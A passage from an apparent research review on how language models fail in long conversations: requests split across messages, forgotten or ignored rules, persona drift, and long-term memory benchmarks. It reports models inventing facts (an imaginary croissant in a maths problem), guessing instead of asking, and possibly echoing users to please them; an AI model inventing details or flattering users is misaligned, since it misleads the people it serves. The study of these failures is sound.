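- In the concatenated condition, all the shards arrive in one message, as a bulleted list.
- In the sharded condition, each message contains at most one shard.

The concatenated condition is a check on the wording. If the shards were badly written or had lost information, scores would fall there too.

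In a sharded conversation, GPT-4o-mini simulates the user. It receives the whole request and the conversation so far, picks the shard that fits best and rewords it slightly. For example, if the model under test asks a question, the simulator can reveal the shard that answers it. The model isn't told that more information is coming. The conversation ends when the model gives a correct answer or the simulator has no shards left. A model may therefore make several attempts, and only the best one counts, whereas it gets a single attempt at a full request. When Laban and colleagues inspected a sample of conversations by hand, they found that simulation errors had disadvantaged the model in fewer than 2%.

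### One maths problem from start to wrong answer

In one of the maths problems, Andrew bakes 200 mini cinnamon rolls and 300 mini blueberry muffins. A regular roll has 600 calories, a regular muffin has 450, and the mini versions have a third as many. The total is 200 × 200 + 300 × 150 = 85,000 calories.

The user simulator began by asking for the total calorie count of Andrew's pastries. Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, assumed four kinds of pastry, including a chocolate croissant and a raspberry mille-feuille, and estimated the calories in each, when it could have asked what Andrew had baked. When the user mentioned the cinnamon rolls and then the muffins, the model added them to its imaginary list and guessed 85 calories per roll and 120 per muffin. The fourth message explained that mini pastries have a third of the usual calories, and the model recalculated the calories in the croissant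 it had made up.

The last two messages gave the calories in a regular roll and a regular muffin. The model used both figures correctly and got 40,000 calories for the rolls and 45,000 for the muffins. But it never added the two totals, and its final answer was 45,000.

A larger model would be less likely to invent a mille-feuille, but larger models also did worse when a problem was split across several messages. GPT-4.1 solved 92% of the maths problems when they were given in full and 71% when they were split.

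### Aptitude and unreliability

Laban and colleagues ran each request ten times in each condition, because a model's answers vary from one run to the next. If S₁ to S_N are the scores from N runs, on a scale from 0 to 100, then:

average performance P = (S₁ + S₂ + … + S_N) / N

aptitude A = 90th percentile of the scores

unreliability U = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Aptitude measures how well a model does on a good run, and unreliability is the gap between its good and bad runs. As on SimpleBench, an average alone can hide unreliable answers. One model might solve the same six requests out of ten on every run, for an average of 60, an aptitude of 60 and an unreliability of 0. Another might solve nine of the ten requests, but each in only six or seven runs out of ten. Its average would also be 60, but its aptitude and unreliability would both be 90.

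The experiment covered 15 models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and more than 200,000 simulated conversations. Sharding lowered the score in 87 of the 88 combinations of model and task. On average, models scored 39% lower with sharded requests than with full ones. With concatenated requests, they kept 95% of their full-request score, so the wording of the shards explains little of the loss. The table shows the average score on each task.

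| Task | Full | Concatenated | Sharded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 72 | 66 | 51 |
| Database queries | 88 | 81 | 36 |
| Software commands | 90 | 89 | 51 |
| Maths problems | 87 | 86 | 60 |
| Table captions | 36 | 36 | 24 |
| Document summaries | 22 | 21 | 14 |

Strong models lost about as much as weak ones. GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.1 8B both lost 38%. Reasoning at length before answering didn't help either. OpenAI's o3 lost 36% and DeepSeek R1 lost 39%.

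Across all the models, aptitude fell by about 16% and unreliability rose by 112%. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro's aptitude fell from 83 to 71, and its unreliability rose from 13 to 50.

These measures exaggerate the contrast. On four of the tasks, answers are either right or wrong, so a model needs only two correct runs out of ten to score an aptitude of 100. If a model's chance of success dropped from 95% to 60% on every request, its aptitude would barely fall, but its unreliability would rise sharply. Still, the same model often solved a request in one conversation and failed it in the next, so the failures were not confined to a few requests that models could never solve when they came in pieces.

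Splitting a request over two messages is enough to cause the problem. Laban and colleagues divided each of 31 requests into between one and eight pieces. GPT-4o's unreliability rose from 19 with one piece to 49 with two. The researchers conclude that the number of pieces matters little after that, although GPT-4o's unreliability rose further, to 71 with eight.

Sharding does not hurt performance on some tasks, such as translation. When the researchers had models translate a German document that arrived two sentences at a time, scores did not fall, because a model can translate each pair of sentences without revising its earlier translations. Sharding does the most harm when a new detail changes the whole answer, such as when a user planning a dinner menu adds that two guests are vegetarian.

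### Early guesses and old mistakes

Models often answer too soon. On the Python and maths tasks, models averaged 31% when they first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64% when they waited until the last fifth. Only the best attempt counts, so a wrong early answer presumably lowers the score by making later attempts worse. The comparison can't prove this, however, since models may also wait more often on requests that are easier for some other reason.

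Once models have answered, they tend to patch the old answer instead of starting again. Their answers grew longer with each attempt, and even the correct Python programs were 27% longer in sharded conversations than with full requests. In the extreme case of the imaginary croissant, the model made up a detail to fill a gap and kept it after the user had supplied a different one.

Conversations with longer replies also scored lower on five of the six tasks, perhaps because longer replies contain more assumptions. For database queries, the conversations with the shortest replies averaged 44% and those with the longest averaged 31%.

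Models also make less use of the middle of a conversation. In the summary task, the user supplies new documents with each message. After eight messages, 20% of the citations in the models' summaries were to documents from the last message, 13% to those from the first, and 8% each to those from the second and third.

### Newer models

In February 2026 Laban's team tested models from GPT-5 onward on the same six tasks. The accuracy loss shrank from 39% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Performance improved most in Python, where some models lost only 10% to 20%. The models included GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6, according to Provenance Brief's summary of the article (2026).

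The headline's "up to 33%" is probably an average rather than a maximum, because the article compares it with 39%, which was an average. The article cites a post on X, and Microsoft's project page has only the original results.

The improvement may also be smaller than it looks. The 39% loss comes from comparing sharded requests with full ones, but The Decoder describes the new test as comparing them with concatenated ones. By that measure, the original 15 models' scores imply a loss of 36% to 37%, so models may have improved by only three or four points in nine months.

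*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports worse results from a separate test, which used the four tasks with right and wrong answers and revealed the shards in a logical order. GPT-5.2 averaged 91% with full requests and 48.5% with sharded ones, losing 47% of its score. The much older GPT-4o-mini lost only 38%, and a reasoning version of DeepSeek V3.2 lost 36%. GPT-5.2 lost more than half of its score on Python, which is hard to reconcile with the improvement The Decoder reports. Liu and colleagues contrast GPT-5.2 with reasoning models, so they may have run it with little or no reasoning.

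Two studies from September 2026 include newer models. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.5 and three older models on the original six tasks. The loss depended heavily on both the task and the model, and the models that did best with full requests did not necessarily hold up best in conversation.

Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, gave ten models, again including GPT-5.6 Luna, questions that require several facts to answer, such as when the creator of a certain film was born. Splitting each question across several messages lowered the models' scores by 17% when they answered from memory. When software searched a collection of documents for them, scores fell by 12% on average and unreliability rose by 47%. These losses are smaller than 33%, but they are not evidence that models have improved, because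 questions with short factual answers leave less to revise than a computer program does.

None of these tests includes GPT-6 Astra or the Claude Fable models, which now match people on SimpleBench.

### Competing explanations

Liu and colleagues think that the problem is a misunderstanding between the user and the model. Developers train models to be helpful, so it is reasonable for a model to guess what an incomplete request means. If the user then adds another detail without objecting to the guess, the model takes this as approval. Liu and colleagues express the idea as a formula for the probability that a model gives response R after conversation C:

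P(R | C) = Σ P(R | I) × P(I | C)

The sum runs over every intention I that the user might have. P(I | C) is the probability the model assigns to that intention, given the conversation C. P(R | I) is the probability that it would give response R if it knew the user wanted I. A model that is excellent at the task may still fail because it has misjudged the intention.

Liu and colleagues also argue that larger models can't solve this problem, because users leave out information that no model could recover. That is true early in a sharded conversation, but by the last message the user simulator has revealed everything. Models given the same shards in a single message do nearly as well as they do with the full request.

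A model's own earlier replies could be causing its mistakes, since it rereads them each time it writes. To test this, Li and colleagues took 2,973 finished conversations, replaced each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. Scores rose by only 2.7 points out of 100 on average. Removing the replies also removes any useful work in them, which may offset some of the benefit.

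The effect was larger in conversations that had gone wrong. Li and colleagues chose 237 in which the model had done clearly worse than with the full request, and replaced one reply at a time. In 64% of these conversations, at least one replacement raised the score. Because the researchers tried about six replacements per conversation, and an unreliable model will sometimes succeed on a second attempt anyway, they also reran some of Qwen3-14B's conversations unchanged. Replacing replies still helped more than rerunning.

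Laban and colleagues provide better evidence with an experiment they call "recap". After a failed conversation, the user told the model that its answers were wrong and repeated all the shards in one message. GPT-4o had solved 59.1% of the requests on four tasks before the recap and 76.6% after it, so the recap rescued 43% of the failed conversations. When given the same list of shards in a new chat, GPT-4o solved 90.9% of requests. A new chat would therefore have rescued at least 78% of the failed conversations, even if all the requests it failed in the new chat were ones it had also failed in conversation. In both cases the latest message contained all the information, so something in the earlier conversation was still interfering.

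A third possibility is that models ask too few questions. Laban and colleagues cite research on conversation logs that found people were 15 times more likely than models to ask follow-up questions. But permission to ask is evidently not enough to stop a model from guessing. Telling GPT-4o that the user might not provide everything at once, and that it could ask for clarification, raised its average score only from 59.1% to 60.2%.

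These explanations are compatible. A model that doesn't ask has to guess, and its guess then becomes part of the conversation, where it can cause the model to misinterpret what the user wants.

### What helps

The table compares remedies on the four tasks whose answers can be marked right or wrong. In the "snowball" method, the user repeats all the earlier shards with each new one.

| Remedy | Model | Sharded | With remedy | Full |
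|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to ask questions | GPT-4o | 59.1 | 60.2 | 93.0 |
| Snowball | GPT-4o | 59.1 | 65.3 | 93.0 |
| Recap | GPT-4o | 59.1 | 76.6 | 93.0 |
| Summary of the conversation | GPT-4o-mini | 53.6 | 54.7 | 86.9 |
| Memory software | GPT-4o-mini | 53.6 | 56.5 | 86.9 |
| Mediator | GPT-4o-mini | 53.6 | 73.9 | 86.9 |
| Mediator | GPT-5.2 | 48.5 | 72.6 | 91.1 |

The recap is less practical than its score suggests, because real users don't know in advance which message will be their last and may not realise that an answer is wrong.

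Developers can also lower a model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its choice of words is. At the lowest setting, GPT-4o's unreliability on full requests fell from 18 to 3. In sharded conversations it was still about 30, even when the user simulator's temperature was also at its lowest. A small difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

Liu and colleagues had the most success with a mediator, a second model that reads the conversation and rewrites it as one complete request. The first model then answers this request without seeing the conversation. The mediator follows written rules that another model derived from a few earlier failures. It recovered between 57% and 62% of the loss in all three models they tested. Software that stored and retrieved facts from the conversation helped far less, so forgetting is probably not the main problem.

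The mediator's success fits both explanations equally well, although Liu and colleagues take it as support for theirs. One of the mediator's rules is to use only details the user provided and ignore the AI's replies, so it also shields the model from its own earlier mistakes.

Users can do something similar by asking the model to consolidate everything they have said and pasting the result into a new chat, as Laban and colleagues suggest. The concatenated scores show how well this could work with a perfect summary. Poor summaries help much less. The simple ones that Liu and colleagues tried raised GPT-4o-mini's score by about a point overall and lowered it on database queries.

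Handa and Azad found that repeating the earlier messages almost eliminated the loss for a group of document search methods that prepare the user's words in a similar way before searching. It didn't do this for models without search.

Training may be a more lasting solution. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trains a model to wait until a request is complete, then answer as it would have if the full request had come in one message. The training examples are the model's own answers to full requests, so nobody has to write new ones. After experiments with five models, the paper concludes that the gap is "largely closeable". But it measures success mainly with Laban and colleagues' simulated users, who always supply every necessary detail by the end, whereas people in ordinary conversation may not.

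### Simulated users and real ones

Laban and colleagues believe that their simulation underestimates the problem. The simulated user reveals something new in each message and never changes its mind. Real users misunderstand the model, lose interest or ask for something impossible.

Real users could also make the task easier. Someone who asked about Andrew's rolls and muffins and got a reply about croissants would probably point out the mistake. The simulator rarely corrected the model, and Liu and colleagues consider this passivity a cause of the loss. People also tend to reveal more than one fact at a time. It is unclear which of these differences matters most, so the 39% and 33% figures are better for comparing models than for estimating how often they fail with real users.

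Some evidence suggests that people do leave out details. In a study that Laban and colleagues cite, people had a complete request in front of them and had to get a chatbot to carry it out. They passed on the entire request only 34% of the time.

But no one seems to have tested how well people answer sharded requests from a user simulator, so it isn't clear how much of the 33% loss people would show too. A person would surely ask what Andrew had baked, but someone who has already planned a dinner might also be slow to rethink it for two vegetarians.

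## Applying earlier facts and staying in character

Suppose a user mentions early in a chat that she broke her leg last week. She spends the next forty messages on a tax form, a lentil recipe and a television series, then asks for weekend ideas. The whole chat still fits in the model's context window.

The model's answer can go wrong in three ways. It may fail to retrieve the fact, so that it couldn't tell her what injury she had mentioned. It may retrieve the fact but not apply it, for example by wishing her a quick recovery and then recommending a walk along the cliffs. Or it may contradict itself, for example by suggesting a museum because it has a lift and later telling her that it has only stairs.

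Suggesting the cliff walk is much like advising someone to walk to the car wash, except that here the user stated the fact that should have decided the answer. Better retrieval would not prevent this mistake, because the model already has the fact.

### MultiChallenge

MultiChallenge, a benchmark from the data company Scale AI, tests models on conversations like this one. Gupta, Siegel and Ayestaran (2026), in *MultiChallenge Update*, describe its four categories:

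- Instruction retention means still following an instruction from much earlier, such as a request to leave nuts out of every recipe.
- Inference memory means using something the user said earlier, such as the broken leg, when it matters to a later question.
- Self-coherence means staying consistent with the model's own earlier replies.
- Reliable version editing means revising a text or plan through several drafts without losing track of the changes.

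For each conversation, human annotators wrote a yes-or-no question about the model's final reply. In the broken leg example, the question might be whether the user could do everything the reply suggests. A judge model answers the question, and that answer determines whether the tested model passes. This method is simple and fairly reliable, but a model that has lost track of the injury can still pass by chance, for instance if it suggests a film. A fail also doesn't show whether the model missed the fact or ignored it.

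In March 2026, Gupta and colleagues revised 54 ambiguous tasks and made Gemini 2.5 Pro the judge, which raised agreement with human graders by more than five percentage points. The table shows some of the new scores.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 65.7% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 63.4% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 63.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 Thinking | 59.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 46.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45.3% |
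| Qwen 235B | 41.2% |

Gemini's score nearly doubled between its earliest and latest generations. Claude improved least of the three leading families, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the strongest model when the benchmark came out in early 2025. GPT-5.1 scored only 0.2 points higher than GPT-5, or about one extra correct answer in 450.

Gupta and colleagues wonder whether 66% is a soft ceiling for current methods. The similar scores of the three top models are weak evidence of that, especially as GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 came out only three months apart. The newest models in the update are from November 2025, and the best SimpleBench score has risen by ten points since then, so today's models may well do better on MultiChallenge too.

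Scores differ more between categories than between the leading models. Gemini 3 Pro scored 82% on inference memory, the category that includes the broken leg. On version editing, the best score was 57.5% and the average was about 38.5%. Models are therefore much better at using a fact about the user than at keeping track of a document over several drafts. Version editing resembles the sharded requests, on which models patched their old answers instead of starting again.

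The update includes no human baseline. People also lose track of changes in a fourth draft, so an ordinary person could score well above 66% or quite close to it.

### Remembering a rule without following it

*When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (Zhu and Yuan, 2026) separates the failures that MultiChallenge combines. Despite the paper's title, its experiment concerns rules that a user sets, not the model's own beliefs.

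In each conversation, the user first states a lasting rule, for example that every answer must have exactly three bullet points. The next few messages stay on a related topic without repeating the rule, and some make it harder to follow by asking for a long explanation. A test question follows at turn 3, 5, 7, 10 or 12. The rules cover formats, numerical limits, characters to play, facts to remember and if-then instructions.

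If the model fails the test question, Zhu and Yuan go back to a copy of the conversation and ask it to state the rule instead. The copy keeps this second question from acting as a reminder. They can then classify each failure using two values. Let b be 1 if the model answers the test question properly and follows the rule, and let r be 1 if it can state the rule:

forgotten: r = 0 and b = 0

remembered but not applied: r = 1 and b = 0

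Seven models gave 125 answers each, and 79 of the 875 answers were failures. In 70 of those 79 (89%), the model could still state the rule.

| Model | Success at turn 3 | Success at turn 12 | Failures, all turns | Rule remembered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 100% | 100% | 0 | – |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 96% | 100% | 2 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 92% | 96% | 5 | 4 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 92% | 96% | 6 | 5 |
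| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 96% | 7 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 88% | 12 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 64% | 54% | 47 | 43 |

Models failed only slightly more often as conversations grew longer. Their average success rate was 90.9% at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12. Without Gemini 3.1 Pro, which accounted for more than half of the failures, the rate rose from 95.3% to 96.0%. This suggests that conversation length isn't the main reason models break rules.

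Longer conversations made little difference either. Zhu and Yuan tested the other six models on numerical, format and if-then rules at turns 12, 30 and 50. The models succeeded in 68, 69 and 65 of 72 cases, a difference that could easily be due to chance. At turn 50, models could state every numerical rule but broke five of 24, each time because they miscounted something in their own answer, which a model can also do in its first reply.

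Some of the published figures must be wrong, because Gemini's 54% would mean 13.5 successes out of the 25 answers at each turn. The paper also gives two conflicting sets of averages for the kinds of rule, although if-then rules rank last and remembered facts first in both. An answer that follows the rule can still count as a failure if it doesn't fully deal with the question, so models may have broken fewer than 70 rules that they remembered.

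The main finding is still plausible because it matches the results for hidden constraints in single questions, where models often identified an obstacle but answered as if it weren't there. At these lengths, a model that recommends the cliff walk has probably retained the fact about the leg but failed to apply it.

### Falling out of character

Staying in character is harder than following a rule about bullet points, because a character should affect nearly every reply. In *Measuring and Controlling Persona Drift in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave personas to pairs of chatbots and had them talk to each other. Models such as Meta's Llama 2 70B drifted significantly from their personas within eight rounds.

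Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2026) tested eight more recent models in *Persistent Personas?* and found that they also kept to their personas less and less as a conversation went on. The decline was greatest when the model also had a task to complete. At first, models with a persona followed instructions less well than the same models without one, but the replies with and without a persona became more similar as the conversation continued.

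People may talk to AI companions for months, so these need a stable character more than most chatbots do. *Best Friends, Not Forever* (Wu, 2026) distinguishes "persona collapse", in which a companion loses its role, boundaries, values or style, from "behavioral drift", in which these erode gradually or repeatedly. The study generated 2,008 conversations with four models and 27 personas, on nine schedules. A 102-item questionnaire and judgements of individual replies measured whether the companion was still in character. Another 110 questions tested whether it knew how the conversation had developed.

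None of the models reliably stayed in character or kept track of the conversation. They correctly answered 44.4% of the questions about the course of the conversation, and did little better than guessing among four options on questions about the user's state. Giving the models more of the conversation, or a memory of it, did not consistently help.

The questionnaire often gave different results from the judgements of individual replies. For instance, a companion might describe itself as blunt and reserved but write warm, chatty messages. Scores also depended on the evaluator, so a single figure for how well a model stays in character means little.

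Judges' scores can also make models look more alike than they are. *Enjoy Your Talk* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used a model as a judge to rate 17 models in conversations of up to ten turns. One rating measured how well replies suited the user's personality and background, including what the user had said before. On one set of users, almost every model scored between 4.4 and 4.9 out of 5. On another set, the models' accuracy in identifying what the user wanted but had not said ranged from 8% to 80%.

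A machine can pass a Turing test despite drift. GPT-5 passed Jones and Bergen's 15-minute games while playing a slangy introvert, although staying in character for two hours would probably be harder.

### Characters that have to make decisions

A model may sound like a cautious person and still make reckless choices. *THEATRON* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) scored models only on their decisions, not on what they said about themselves. Four models (GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B) traded Apple or Tesla shares over 102 days of real prices from the first half of 2025. Each day they read the price, the news and company filings, saw how their last decision had turned out, and chose to buy, hold or sell. The prompt gave each model an overconfident, loss-averse or herd-following persona. Each combination of model, share, persona and prompt style ran five times, for 360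 runs in total.

The personas clearly affected behaviour. With the simplest prompt, decisions differed significantly from those of the same model without a persona in all 24 comparisons. To find out whether each persona led to a distinct and repeatable way of trading, Wang and colleagues calculated a ratio:

separation = average difference between runs with different personas / average difference between runs with the same persona

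The difference between two runs is either the share of days on which they made different decisions or the average gap between their running returns. A separation ratio near 1 means the persona hardly matters, because two runs of the same character differ about as much as runs of different characters. GPT-5.4 mini's separation ratio on Apple shares was 2.9 for decisions but only 1.2 for returns.

A model can have a high ratio without playing its character well. As an overconfident Tesla trader, Gemini 2.5 Flash bought on all 102 days in all five runs. This consistency raises the ratio, but the model had reduced the character to a single habit. The AI system that impersonated Wellyanto exaggerated in a similar way by repeatedly writing "Yo bruh". GPT-5.4 mini had the opposite problem, as its final returns on Tesla varied widely across runs with the same persona, market and news, with a standard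 deviation of 22 percentage points.

Loss-averse traders were the hardest characters for the models to play, perhaps because the role depends on what has just happened. Wang and colleagues expected these traders to hold more often after a loss than after a gain, compared with the same model without a persona, but no model did so to a statistically significant degree. Worked examples, step-by-step reasoning and extra training for Qwen3-8B changed the decisions but did not reliably fix either problem.

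THEATRON can't show whether a model drifts out of character over time, because the prompt repeats the persona every day. *FinPersona-Bench* (2026) is designed to measure that drift over long periods. It replaces historical prices with a simulated market in which the visible price can differ from a hidden true value, so testers have an objective standard for judging a trader's decisions.

### Is the persona diluted?

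The most common explanation for drift involves attention, the mechanism by which a language model decides how much each earlier word should influence the next one. The weights add up to 1, so every new message competes with the persona prompt for a share. In a simplified version, suppose the prompt has m words and the conversation n words, and the model gives each word of the prompt w times as much weight as each word of the conversation. The prompt's share of the attention is then:

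share = mw / (mw + n)

If w is 1, a 500-word prompt gets half of the attention after 500 words of conversation, but only 5% after 9,500 words. To keep the prompt's share at half, the model would then have to weight each word of the prompt 19 times as heavily as each word of the conversation. The formula allows this, but according to *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), Patel and colleagues argue that language models lack "executive control", the capacity to focus harder on a task as distractions build up.

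Li and colleagues supported the idea in 2024 with theory and measurements of attention, but several later results don't fit it. One is the nearly constant success rate in Zhu and Yuan's conversations. Another comes from *ContextEcho* (2026), which measured how far 23 models moved away from their usual assistant manner in long coding sessions. Many coding tools shorten a long session by replacing the earlier part with a summary. If length caused the change in manner, shortening the session should reverse it, but it did not do so reliably. The summary may have preserved some of the session's tone, so the test isn't conclusive.

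*Point of Order* (2025) found that characters sometimes became more recognisable as a conversation went on. The study simulated speakers at civic meetings, using either prompts alone or models with extra training on meeting transcripts, and measured how accurately each speech could be matched to its speaker. Between the early and late parts of a simulation, accuracy changed by 0.128 on average with prompts alone and by 0.080 with training. With the trained models the change was often an improvement, probably because a long simulation looks more like the transcripts they had learned from. Simple dilution would not produce such an improvement. However, training reduced the drift in only 12 of 18 comparisons, so it is far from a complete solution.

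### Going back to being an assistant

Developers train chatbots to be helpful, polite assistants, and a model may slip back into that role when it stops playing another one. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that replies with and without a persona grew more similar, which fits this explanation. Zhu and Yuan's observation that models fell into a generic assistant voice even though they could still recall the character fits it too. These findings don't prove that anything pulls the model back to the assistant role, because it would also return to its default manner if the persona prompt simply lost its influence.

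Models can also drift from their default character during a conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) studied three downloadable models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and found a direction in their internal activity that tracks how close a model is to its assistant character. The models often moved away from that character over the course of philosophical or therapy-like conversations. They sometimes moved back towards it in writing tasks, and generally stayed put in coding conversations.

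ContextEcho seems to contradict the result for coding, since 17 of its 23 models drifted by 0.3 or more on a scale where the largest drift was 1.0. It tested much newer models, judged their written replies rather than their internal activity, and used long sessions in which the model works as an agent. Any of these differences could explain the disagreement. Neither a model's family nor its use of extended reasoning was enough to predict how much it would drift.

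Emotional messages seem to make a model drift from whichever character it is playing. In *The Assistant Axis*, that character was the assistant. In Zhu and Yuan's conversations, 71% of the failures to keep up an assigned character followed an emotionally charged message, although there were at most 18 such failures. When a gruff character turns gentle because someone is upset, the model may have lapsed, or it may be doing what a gruff person would do.

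*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes an argument that could explain drift in both directions. On this view, the assistant is an underspecified fictional character, and the model fills the gaps with patterns from its training text. The assistant would then be only one of the characters a conversation can produce. This is a reasonable explanation of the findings, but it is hard to test because it doesn't predict which way a given conversation will go.

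### Copying the other speaker

Two chatbots in conversation sometimes start to sound alike, which researchers call echoing. In *SPASM*, Luo and Laban (2026) thought this might come partly from confusion about who had said what. A chat model normally receives each message labeled as the user's or the assistant's. When two models talk to each other, each message is one model's output and the other's input, so a shared transcript can mislabel the speakers for one of them. Luo and Laban stored the conversation with the speakers' real identities and gave each model its own version, with every message marked as coming from itself or its partner.

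They tested this with 50 characters seeking advice or support, three conversations per character and up to 20 messages in each. To measure drift, they asked the character the same questions about its concerns, emotions and motives before the conversation and at intervals during it. Software turned each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, written E below, and compared the later answer with the first:

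drift at turn t = 1 − cos(E(answer at start), E(answer at turn t))

The cosine is 1 when two answers point in the same direction, which makes the drift 0. The new labels reduced drift in all three models (GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen-Plus). Emotional drift in GPT-4o-mini fell by about three quarters of a standard deviation, and human checkers found no echoing.

This is the best evidence for any of the proposed mechanisms, because the problem shrank when the researchers changed only how the history was presented. But a chatbot that talks to a person normally receives the right labels, so mislabelling can't explain why it drifts in those conversations. It may still copy the user because training rewards replies that people like. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* suggests that this tendency to please may compound the problem. Li and colleagues' earlier finding of drift within eight rounds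 came from pairs of chatbots, which may drift faster than a chatbot with a human partner.

The drift formula counts some realistic changes in a character as failures. Someone who comes for help with anxiety and leaves reassured should describe their emotions differently at the end. A character whose answers never changed would get a perfect score of 0 but seem less human.

### Reminders

If a model remembers a rule but doesn't apply it, repeating the rule just before each reply may help. In Zhu and Yuan's experiments, this alone recovered 62% of the lost compliance and added 13% to the amount of text. In ContextEcho, a reminder made the replies of all 23 models sound more like their usual replies. This happened even with models that had barely drifted, so the reminder works as a general reset rather than a specific fix for drift.

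Reminders also have to be updated when the user changes the rules. Zhu and Yuan tried 35 cases in which the user changed or cancelled a rule but the software kept repeating the old one. The models obeyed the old rule in 74% of these cases. When the software updated its list, they never did so. Similarly, a model constantly reminded of the broken leg might keep recommending films after the user said the plaster was off. None of MultiChallenge's four categories tests for this mistake, which is the same kind of excessive caution that CORE-100 found with hidden constraints.

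### How consistent people are

People also change their manner during a conversation and from one partner to another. *REALTALK* (2025) collected 21 days of messages between real people and used measures of emotional intelligence to compare how each participant behaved with two partners. Some people behaved much the same with both, while others adapted. The largest differences were in how quickly they became close to the other person. An interrogator who treats every change of tone as a sign of a machine would misjudge many people.

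REALTALK compares two relationships, however, and doesn't show how often a person contradicts themselves or overlooks a fact within a single long chat. Zhu and Yuan had people check the automated marking but didn't have them take the test. People would probably make some of the same mistakes, such as writing four bullet points instead of three at turn 50. They would be less likely to plan a cliff walk for a friend in plaster, but nobody seems to have measured the difference.

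## Remembering earlier conversations

Suppose the user with the broken leg closes the chat and starts a new one a month later. The new chat's context window is empty, so the model can remember her leg only if other software copies some of the earlier chat into that window.

The simplest method is to save every message and add the whole history to each new prompt. Nothing gets lost, but the model has to reread months of conversation before every reply, and the history may eventually outgrow the context window. The alternative is to keep the history in a database and retrieve only what seems relevant. Some systems store the original messages. Others, called explicit memory systems, have a language model write extracts, such as single facts ("broke her leg in March"), summaries of whole sessions, or notes that link to one another.

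The software usually retrieves stored texts by comparing their meaning with that of the user's new message, using the same cosine measure that Luo and Laban used for drift. It then adds the most similar texts, often the top ten, to the prompt. An older method, BM25, instead ranks texts by the words they share with the message.

### One memory from start to finish

Suppose a user mentions in March that she has a broken leg, while asking for recipes she can cook sitting down. In May she says the plaster is off but hills still hurt. In June she asks for weekend ideas. The model can suggest a flat walk only if the system recorded the injury in March, updated the record in May, and retrieves and uses it in June.

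Saving a fact to memory is hard when the user mentions it only in passing. *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) includes such cases. For example, its simulated user mentions that she has bought a car while asking for help with car insurance. In the test, Coze, a commercial chatbot with a memory, often failed to record such facts. A system that keeps only extracts from conversations has to guess which facts will matter later.

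In May the system should replace "leg in plaster" but keep a record of the injury. In the same study's August 2024 tests, ChatGPT's memory tended to overwrite important information as a chat went on. A system can also make the opposite mistake and keep the outdated fact. *Eywa* (Joshi, 2026) lists related errors, such as using a fact about the wrong person or from the wrong period.

Retrieval may fail in June because a request for weekend ideas has little in common with a message about plaster. *Relevance Is Not Sufficiency* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a real failure of this kind. A user asked how many days a camera's remote shutter release had taken to arrive. The system found the order, dated 5 February, and several other messages about photography, but missed the message about its arrival on 10 February. It replied with something about selling an old tripod. Everything it retrieved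 was on topic, but the answer needed both dates.

Finally, a model may have the fact but not use it properly. When Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4o only the sessions that contained the answer, it still got 13% of the questions wrong. Telling it to take notes on each session first reduced the error rate to 8%.

If each of the four steps works 95% of the time, independently of the others, a memory survives all four only 81% of the time. Questions that depend on several facts are harder still. If the software finds each fact 95% of the time, it will find all six facts that a question needs only 74% of the time.

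*Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured where six memory systems lose information. In one test, the answering model did not have to search and was given whatever notes each system had stored about the relevant messages. With four of the systems, the model still did much worse than with the original messages, so these systems had lost information when they wrote their notes. The other two, MemoryBank and A-Mem, had kept nearly everything, but scored 21 to 22 points lower when they had to search for it. Having to search the original messages lowered scores by about as much, so better notes alone would not solve the problem.

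### LoCoMo, LongMemEval and BEAM

In the three best-known tests of long-term memory, a model answers questions about a long, mostly generated history. The tests give the history's length in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads.

LoCoMo, from 2024, has 1,986 questions about ten human-checked dialogues between pairs of chatbots with personas. A dialogue has about 600 turns and 16,000 tokens, spread over as many as 32 sessions, according to *RL-Guided Temporal Localization for Dual-Channel Retrieval in Long-Horizon Agent Memory* (2026). One question is "How many screenplays has Joanna written?" To answer it, a system has to collect mentions from several sessions and work out which of them refer to the same screenplay. *Beyond Recall* (2026) gives the original scores as 32.1% for GPT-4 Turbo, 37.8% for a version of GPT-3.5 with a 16,000-token window, 41.4% for the best retrieval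 method and 87.9% for people.

Wu and colleagues' LongMemEval has 500 questions about conversations between a user and an assistant, such as "What degree did I graduate with?" (reproduced in *SGMem*, 2025). The questions test five abilities: extracting a fact, combining facts from several sessions, reasoning about time, keeping up with changes, and declining to answer when the history doesn't contain the answer. Each question has its own history, in which the relevant sessions are mixed in with unrelated ones. Each history is about 115,000 tokens long in the standard version and about 1.5 million in a longer one.

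*Beyond a Million Tokens* (Tavakoli, Salemi and colleagues, 2025) introduced BEAM, a benchmark of 100 conversations that are each between 100,000 and 10 million tokens long. Its 2,000 questions cover ten types of task, including summarising, putting events in order, keeping track of updates and noticing that the user has contradicted themselves. A question about an update might ask when a report is due after the user has given one deadline and, much later in the conversation, changed it. A model judges each answer against a list of points and scores each point 0, 0.5 or 1.

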